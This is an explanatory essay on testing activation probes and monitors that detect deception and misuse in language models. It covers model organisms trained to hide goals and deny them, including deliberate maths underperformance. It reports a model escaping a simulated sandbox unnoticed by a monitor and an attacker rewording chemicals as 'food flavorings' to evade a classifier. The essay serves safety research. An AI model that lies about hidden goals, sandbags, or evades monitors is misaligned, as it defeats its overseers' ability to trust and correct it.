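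For the other probe, the model played characters with a reason to lie, such as an athlete hiding an injury from the coach before an important game. AI wrote most of these scenarios.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the instruction probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that in some of the test scenarios, such as insider trading, the model deceives without being instructed to. The probe therefore seems to detect more than the instruction. But a conversation about insider trading also mentions secrecy, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

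### False statements that deceive nobody

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both probes on answers that are honest by design. Some of the answers are false, but the model gives them openly as part of a joke, a game or a job, so any answer the probes flag is a false positive.

| Task | Example of an answer | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The Mona Lisa is "utterly-unknown" | 87% to 100% |
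| "Wrong answers only" game | The Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | 87% to 100% |
| Reciting an actor's line | A student's grandmother had surgery | 87% to 100% |
| Playing a medieval peasant | The human eye can see evil spirits | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Playing an alien | Russia is the largest country | Below 36% |
| Paraphrasing a character's lie | The athlete's ankle hardly hurts any more | Below 36% |
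| Translating a character's lie | A healthy employee feels ill | Below 36% |

The role-play probe had the higher false positive rate on every task.

Recitation and translation are useful to compare because in both the model repeats somebody else's lie. The printed recitation contains only the lie, while in the printed translation and paraphrase the model adds a sentence or more explaining what it has done. Gupta and colleagues average the probe's score over the whole answer, so these honest additions could lower the average. Alternatively, the model may represent speaking a line differently from reporting one. Rescoring the answers without the added sentences would help to decide between these explanations.

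The study reports false positive rates but no AUROC for distinguishing real lies from these harmless answers. If real lies score higher than these answers, a higher threshold would remove some false alarms. The instruction probe was also trained on incomplete statements but tested here on complete answers. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes under these conditions.

### Which concept failed

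A detector of false statements should flag sarcasm and replies to "wrong answers only" prompts, if we take the words literally. A deception detector that flags them is making a mistake, because nobody is trying to mislead anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* points out that developers sometimes call a probe a deception detector when its training labels effectively teach it to detect lies.

Renaming the probes "falsehood detectors" would be changing the label to fit the mistakes, like widening "burglary request" to "burglary-related topic". We can also test the new name. If the other peasant answers are as false as the one about evil spirits, a falsehood detector should fire on most of them. The role-play probe does, but the instruction probe fires on only 4%, so the new name doesn't fit it. The alien task is less informative because the printed answer about Russia is true, so neither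 a deception detector nor a falsehood detector should fire on it.

Another possible proxy is the answer that the model is supposed to give. If we train a truth probe only on conversations in which the model should answer honestly, the expected answer is always the true one. If we then tell the model to answer a yes-or-no question falsely, the two become opposites, and a probe that tracks the expected answer will be wrong every time, even if the activations still contain the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses this argument to explain how truth probes can score below chance on deceptive prompts, where an earlier study reported an AUROC of 0.374.

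### Why labelled cases are scarce

Smith and colleagues argue that we lack examples we can confidently label as strategic deception. They say deception involves intent, which depends on what the model believes, what it is trying to achieve and what it would have done in other circumstances. They add that a reply that looks deceptive may instead be a reflexive response to cues in the prompt, or a role the model is playing. They also found systematic flaws in the labels of the honesty benchmark MASK, whose creators had reported 86.4% agreement.

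Gupta and colleagues found a simpler problem in another benchmark, DeceptionBench. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt omitted the fact that would make the reply deceptive. In one scenario, a client asks the model to show tax officials a certificate for a charitable donation that never took place. The grader has that information, but the prompt doesn't mention it.

Instructed lies are much easier to collect than spontaneous ones, but they can hide a detector's weaknesses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports lie detectors with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter model, using test data that mixed instructed and spontaneous lies. The detectors separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but at the threshold in use they flagged only 9% of the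 smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Training the detector on the model's own replies didn't solve the problem.

Wording can also reveal which replies are lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a collection in which a Llama model tells 139 lies, and in 125 of them it denies knowing an answer that it has been shown to know. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. A probe that scores 0.92 on this collection therefore barely improves on this check.

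### Statements the model believes are false

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of intent by targeting a narrower category, *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes are false. A true statement counts if the model believes it is false, but aNon-false statement that merely misleads doesn't count if the model believes it.

They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may clearly establish a fact, for example in a tool's output. The model may consistently give one answer in a neutral setting and then change it under pressure. Or the model's training may have required it to learn the fact. None of these practical tests requires the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for.

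Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood *contextual* if the conversation alone shows that the model knows better. Otherwise it is *introspective*, and we need to know something about the model to label it as a lie. For example, a model that denies having a hidden goal is lying only if it believes it has the goal.

The narrower target changes which detections count as false positives. Under the team's labelling rules for its training data, a role or an instruction never makes a false assertion truthful, and the data include lies from the bluffing game Werewolf. By this standard, a detector could be right to flag answers given under the instruction "wrong answers only". Sarcasm is less clear, since a sarcastic speaker doesn't really assert the literal words. The team's evaluations don't include sarcasm or recited lines, so we can't tell whether the new probes would do better than the old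 ones on Gupta and colleagues' tests.

### The training conversations

The training set, called FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of them ending in a knowing falsehood. For 19 of the 28 kinds, the team mostly took an existing conversation and added a question about it. The same reply can then be true or false:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you respond truthfully just now?" | Is the reply false? |
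|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes, I was being straight with you." | No |
| Deceptive | "Yes, I was being straight with you." | Yes |
| Honest | "No, my response contained inaccuracies." | Yes |
| Deceptive | "No, my response contained inaccuracies." | No |

About a third of the replies to these added questions are fixed text of this sort. In those conversations the reply doesn't reveal the label, so the probe has to use the context. The team also balanced reply length and the number of messages across the two labels.

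Other conversations involve bluffing games, users who press the model to abandon a correct answer, and tasks where an assistant misreports a tool's output. Almost all the training conversations rely on context or well-known facts, so that their labels don't depend on which model we are testing.

The labels are cleaner than those in many earlier collections, but the estimated error rate of 0.74% should be treated with caution. It measures disagreement with another language model, Claude Fable 5, rather than with people. Four cheaper models also had to agree on every label, which removes debatable cases as well as mistakes. Gemma 3 27B and a modified version of it wrote 47% of the replies, including most of the falsehoods written under a hidden instruction. A probe could therefore have learned Gemma's style, although this would help little in detecting lies that other models wrote.

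### Reading many tokens and layers

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on the same six layers. Two, a linear probe and a small neural network, read only one token near the end. The other two read every token in the last question and reply.

One of these, which we'll call the covariance probe, compresses each token's activations into a shorter list of numbers, then uses their averages and a summary much like a Gram matrix, so it ignores the order of the tokens. The *axial probe* is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and between layers, so it can also use token order. For the largest Qwen model in the study, it has about 7.3 million parameters, compared with 24,582 for the linear probe.

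On held-out FIBS conversations, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and the covariance probe 0.997. The linear probe averaged 0.925 across its six layers. Ignoring the order of the activations apparently lowers AUROC very little here, though each token's activations already reflect the text before it.

The researchers usually score a conversation by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and filling in the answer themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The *contrast score* is

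c = s(Yes) − s(No)

where *s* is the probe's score for each version. Suppose that after a lie the scores are 3 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", so the contrast is 4. After an honest answer they might be −2 and 2, which gives −4. If an alarming topic raises every score by 5, neither contrast changes. This removes any proxy that affects both versions equally, but not one that affects "Yes" more than "No".

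### More conversations or more variety

The team then tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had a secret instruction to pursue a side task while working for a user. After each step, they asked the agent about unrequested actions and filled in a denial and an admission as answers. On two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's visible text and actions.

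The agent's activations can reflect the secret instruction, while those text monitors don't see it, so the comparison favours the probes. But recognising the instruction wouldn't be enough for such a high score. For the largest Qwen agent, the negative examples consist of 11,021 steps by agents without the instruction and 5,875 steps by agents that had it but hadn't yet acted on it. A probe that detected only the instruction would rank the positives above the first group and tie with the second, for an AUROC of

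(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 = 0.83

Increasing the training set from 39,000 conversations to about 153,000 raised the average AUROC for all four probes on each of three large models, though often by less than 0.01. The largest gain, 0.175, was for the small neural network on Kimi K3.

Using more kinds of conversation helped surprisingly little. On one model, the researchers kept the number of conversations fixed and changed how many of the 28 kinds they came from. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more kinds and one showed a clear loss. With 6,000 conversations, using more than one kind raised AUROC by up to 0.049. With 39,000, AUROC differed by at most 0.005 between 14 and 28 kinds.

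The team couldn't test whether one kind of lie would be enough for a large training set, because no single kind had enough examples. Many of the kinds also use the same method of adding a question, so they may be more alike than their names make them seem. The comparison used only SHADE-Arena, and variety could matter more for detecting lies in ordinary conversation.

### Lies about what the model believes

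To test introspective falsehoods, the team asked models multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then told the model that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. Sometimes the model switched to that option and argued for it without mentioning the key. The team then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and a "Yes" was a lie. The honest comparison used the same question with a key that agreed with the model's original answer.

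The axial probe separated these cases almost perfectly on the Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. With a threshold chosen on FIBS, it caught 53% to 97% of the lies on most models and flagged at most 7% of the honest replies. But on the two models with the fewest active parameters, the axial and covariance probes flagged 20% to 97% of the honest replies.

A model's consistent answer to such a question is usually correct, so the probe could be detecting that the model argued for a wrong answer, whether or not the model believed it. Questions on which the model is confidently mistaken would show whether the probe detects wrong answers or the model's disbelief in them. If seeing the answer key leads the model to switch from a wrong answer to the right one, a belief detector should still fire when the model denies the key's influence.

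Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But the team left out 81% to 92% of the answers because their grader, another language model, didn't consider them clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. For each model, the honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, so differences in topic could have helped the probes separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Some answers graded as deceptive may also not have been, since a model that repeats a false claim may believe it.

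### The same denial from two models

The most revealing experiment uses *model organisms*, models that researchers have fine-tuned to misbehave in a known way. One secretly promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs when users ask about renting computer chips, and denies this if asked. Another has a different hidden goal. When someone asks both models about one of these goals, both deny having it, but only the model with that goal is lying.

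The researchers removed the models' reasoning, which would have given the lie away, and left conversations with the same structure. The axial probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The visible wording can't explain this if both models make the same denial, but the models wrote their own replies, so the style may differ slightly. A control from *The Geometry of Lies* would check for such differences by having the original model, without fine-tuning, read the same conversations. If a detector separates the lies only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it isn't relying on the text.

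Differences between the two models could still help a probe separate the denials. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on almost any text, so a classifier trained to tell the models apart could separate the denials perfectly without detecting a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probe on FIBS, which would not have taught it to tell the models apart, but it might happen to give one model higher scores on everything.

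Comparing answers from one model removes this possibility. The probe separated the Bird Labs model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. But the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the probe might respond to any question about the subject the model was specially trained on.

The team built this model to have the goal only when its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For a free user, it behaves like the original model, so the same denial is true. The two prompts differ by one line. For enterprise users, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a threshold that flags at most 2% of honest answers. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs.

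The model and the question are the same in both cases, so neither a general difference between models nor the subject of the question can easily explain this result. The subject does seem to have some effect, since even for free users, denials about Bird Labs scored higher than honest answers about other goals (AUROC 0.745). The team also kept only the enterprise denials whose removed reasoning clearly showed a lie, which makes the lies easier to detect.

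The one remaining alternative is that the probe responds to an active goal the model has learned to conceal, whether or not the current statement is false. The researchers also trained this model to reveal its goal when an enterprise user gives a password, and it did so in 99 of 100 trials. Running the probe on these confessions would test the alternative, because the goal is active but the statement is true, so a lie detector should give them low scores.

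### Asking the model instead

A much simpler method did about as well on hidden goals. After asking "Did you respond truthfully?", the team compared the probabilities that the model itself gave to "No" and "Yes":

self-report = log p(No) − log p(Yes)

The self-report score can detect a lie even when the model answers "Yes" every time. If the model gives "No" a probability of 5% after lies and 0.1% after honest answers, the score separates the two perfectly. The table compares the self-report score's AUROC with the axial probe's on all eight model organisms.

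| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Gets maths wrong in English on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 |

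The median was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for self-report. At a false positive rate of 2%, the median share of lies caught was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report. So the large training set gave the probe little or no overall advantage on this task. It did help on the agent benchmarks, where the best probe caught more hidden side-task steps than self-report at a 1% false positive rate.

The probe did worst on the maths model, catching only 5% of its lies at a 2% false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this model. When they placed an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

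This explanation isn't very convincing. The team counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that it knew better, and in the printed example the model wrote outright there that training had made it underperform at maths. If that reasoning is good evidence of belief for the other seven models, it should be for this one too. Otherwise we could excuse any missed lie by deciding that the model didn't believe what it denied. The example added to the conversation also contains a deliberately wrong answer, so the later denial is partly a contextual falsehood, which the probe was trained to detect.

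### Less favourable results on the same models

Cooney and colleagues (2026), who built the other seven model organisms, had found probes much less effective at detecting the models' lies. Their best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the axial probe in a similar test on the seven models. Both scores are for lies where the model's reasoning revealed its hidden goal, and the axial probe's input in this test still included that reasoning.

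Cooney and colleagues trained each probe on the model's own answers about which country a famous city is in. They told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep lying, and then asked whether it had lied. This training data is narrow for detecting a hidden goal, but the difference in data may not explain most of the gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained linear probes on single layers with FIBS, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across layers. The median at the worst layer was no improvement over 0.75, despite the much larger training set.

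The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different questions and different honest answers. Cooney and colleagues compared lies with answers to control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used honest denials of other hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues also averaged their results over two versions of the base model. On the maths model, their simpler probe did slightly better than the axial probe, scoring about 0.74 against 0.70.

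## Deciding how far to trust an internal monitor

A developer whose deception probe has an AUROC of 0.99 still has to decide what to do when it fires. Logging the conversation does little harm if the probe is wrong, but blocking a user or concluding that a model is lying requires much better evidence.

### An order of testing

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest test, because a bad result there can save the cost of the others.

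| Test | What we do | If the monitor does badly | If it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Train a word-count classifier on the same labels and compare | Its accuracy is no evidence that it uses more than word counts | It uses something that word counts miss, which could be another proxy |
| Controlled rewrites | Vary the concept and a likely proxy separately | It depends on that proxy | It doesn't depend much on that proxy, at least in texts like these |
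| Same-words test | Compare identical statements that are lies in one case and honest in another | It can't reliably catch lies that the text doesn't reveal | The visible statement doesn't explain its score |
| Intervention | Alter the activations that the monitor reads and watch what the model does | We can't claim that the model uses this information | The model's behaviour depends on those activations |

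If the rewrites show that the monitor depends on a proxy, its developer can retrain it on decorrelated data, as Devbunova did, and then repeat the test with texts from new sources.

The same-words test takes more work because it needs cases where we know what the model believes, such as the model organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues used. A monitor for lies about hidden goals needs this test because it can't rely entirely on the text. The test is unnecessary for some other monitors, such as one that detects requests for help with a burglary, because those requests are usually harmful for their content, which the monitor can read in the text.

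The intervention matters mainly for claims about how the model works. Gupta and colleagues argue that claims about behaviour and claims about causes inside a model need different kinds of evidence. But an intervention can't replace the rewrites because, as with the burglary probe, its effect alone doesn't show whether the monitor tracks the concept or the usual wording.

### How often an alarm is right

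Suppose a monitor does as well in use as the axial probe did on the Bird Labs model. It catches 94% of lies, a figure known as its *recall*, and flags 2% of honest transcripts. Suppose also that 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 transcripts, the monitor catches 94 of the 100 deceptive ones and flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right, or *precision*, is

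94 / (94 + 1,998) = 4.5%

On a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. That share falls when honest transcripts are so common that the 2% it wrongly flags far outnumber the lies.

Now suppose that 5% of the honest transcripts are fiction, on which the monitor fires 90% of the time. That is about how often the older deception probes fired on sarcasm and recited lines. The fiction adds 4,496 false alarms, while the other honest transcripts produce 1,898, so precision falls to

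94 / (94 + 4,496 + 1,898) = 1.4%

Fiction causes 70% of the false alarms here, so a developer who reads a sample of them should soon notice the problem. A test set without fiction would not have revealed it.

For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low takes many honest transcripts. Even if the monitor flags none of 3,000, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still 0.1%.

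The labels have to be very accurate too. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of honest transcripts as deceptive, a random sample will contain about five mislabelled transcripts for every real lie. Automated reviewers can disagree by much more than this. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model replies with different judge models and cut-off rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

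A monitor that checks an agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 2% false positive rate per step and independent errors, an honest run of 50 steps would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues had trouble with false positives in the long episodes of BashArena. They dealt with this by asking the agent specifically about "a hidden side task" instead of asking whether it had done anything the user didn't request. That works if we know what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

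### Missed cases

Suppose the monitor catches 94% of lies that use typical wording but only 20% of the others. If all 100 lies avoid the typical wording, it catches 20 of them and still raises 1,998 false alarms. Reviewers would receive about 2,000 alarms whether the lies used typical wording or not, so they couldn't tell from the number of alarms that the monitor was missing most of the lies.

The lack of an alarm would also be much weaker evidence that a transcript is honest. Transcripts in general have a 0.1% chance of being deceptive. With 94 lies caught, the chance for an unflagged transcript falls to 0.006%, but with 20 caught, it falls only to 0.08%.

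*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* provides real figures for a similar problem. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For one test, they had another model work each attack into a story, then checked that Gemini's response was still harmful. They also collected harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. These are the results for the probe they selected for further experiments:

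| Gemini probe test | Attack? | Resembles a typical attack? | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for an attack | Yes | Yes | 91.4% |
| Attack worked into a story | Yes | No | 57.5% |
| Harmless security question | No | Yes | 6.7% |
| Ordinary coding request | No | No | 0.7% |

If we calculate average effects as we did for the burglary detector, an attack raises the firing rate by 71 percentage points and a resemblance to typical attacks raises it by 20. This probe therefore tracks its concept far better than the invented burglary detector did. But it misses 42% of the attacks written as stories, and an attacker can always choose to write a story. The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because the probe's training data included harmless security questions but none of these stories.

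### Probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Long inputs caused the worst failure in the Gemini tests. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks, but it missed 99.1% of attacks placed before, after or between whole code repositories. Averaging diluted the harmful sentences, as it did in the stories about ambition. A developer who saw only the results on short prompts would have had no warning of this.

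The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. Using the highest score can cause false alarms, though. Another probe in the Gemini study caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

Even the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that develop gradually over a conversation, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same conversations as text, missed 14% but flagged 20% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the probe.

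The researchers also had to decide how many false alarms to accept. They chose each threshold to minimise

(50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

on ordinary requests and short attacks. This may look as if they cared more about false alarms than about attacks, but the two rates apply to very different numbers of requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, one percentage point on the false positive rate means 999 false alarms per 100,000 requests, while one point on the miss rate means a single missed attack. The weights then treat one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms.

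The best results came from using the probe for easy cases and a language model for uncertain ones. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. This work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.

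During a month of trials on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly 1 in 110 of those the probe had flagged. Users would not have tolerated having every flagged exchange blocked, but using the probe as a first filter cut computation to 3.5% of what Anthropic's previous system needed.

The 0.05% isn't a false positive rate, because nobody knows how many of those exchanges were harmful. If 1 exchange in 10,000 was harmful and the system caught them all, four fifths of its refusals would still have been mistakes.

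Attackers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious weakness. None found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence about weapons questions, but it isn't evidence of how well a probe would detect deception.

In an earlier comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe resisted attacks almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe may be responding to scientific vocabulary rather than danger, though Cunningham and colleagues don't test this. They found that the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with another text classifier's. The probe and the Haiku classifier therefore tend to make different mistakes, which helps explain why they work well together.

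### Monitors that read an agent's text

Developers commonly monitor agents with another language model, which reads the agent's actions, written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

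According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, which leaves a monitor no written reasoning to read. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best.

In another test, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. With the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs where the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers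 monitoring useful.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. This is a good reason to develop monitors that read activations, but it isn't evidence that the existing ones work, so they still have to pass the same tests.

### When a proxy is good enough

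A proxy can be a good first filter if a second check follows. Suppose a reviewer checks the alarms from the monitor with 94% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and confirms 95% of the real lies and 1% of the false alarms. About 89 real lies and 20 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 4.5% to 82%.

This depends on the reviewer not making the same mistakes as the monitor. If the reviewer is a language model that also mistakes fiction for deception, it might confirm half of the false alarms. Precision would then be only 8%. It's therefore worth testing the reviewer on the monitor's false alarms, and not just on a general test set.

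The second check also can't recover anything that the filter missed. It could correct most of the invented burglary detector's false alarms, but requests that the detector missed because they lacked the usual words would never reach the reviewer. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold, and its developer should worry more about misses than about false alarms.

A proxy may also be enough if the traffic is stable and nobody has a reason to avoid the proxy. A shop routing complaints to the right department can probably rely on words like "refund". To check that this still works, the shop can regularly label a random sample of the messages the detector didn't flag. If a sample of 300 contains no complaints, the true share among unflagged messages is probably below 1%. That sample would be far too small to check for something as rare as 1 message in 1,000.

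### When a proxy is not good enough

Rare, serious cases are the hardest to test for, because a developer may have only 20 confirmed examples of the behaviour. Even if the monitor catches all 20, its true recall could be as low as 86% (the 95% lower limit). This also assumes that future cases will resemble those 20, which may well be false if someone is trying to avoid the monitor. Attackers got past one of Anthropic's earlier text classifiers by having the model refer to chemical ingredients as "food flavorings". For such uses, I think a monitor should at least pass the controlled rewrites, including some written by people trying to defeat it.

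Developers should test a probe again in each new domain, as the failure on long prompts illustrates. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training conversations are largely artificial and that only 5.5% of them include written reasoning. Their probes still did well on agents that reason at length, but a developer couldn't have safely assumed that they would. Before using such a probe on medical advice, for example, a developer should fix the threshold and then measure the probe's error rates on medical conversations.

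Training a model against a monitor can also stop the monitor's signal from tracking the concept, so the monitor needs testing again afterwards.

Evidence about a model's motives requires the most caution. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining even when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

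When a probe fires on a false denial, the same two explanations are possible, even if the probe has passed the same-words test. The model may be trying to make the user believe something false, or training may have taught it to deny certain things whenever they come up. To tell which, a developer would have to change what the user appears to know and see whether the model changes its answer to fit.
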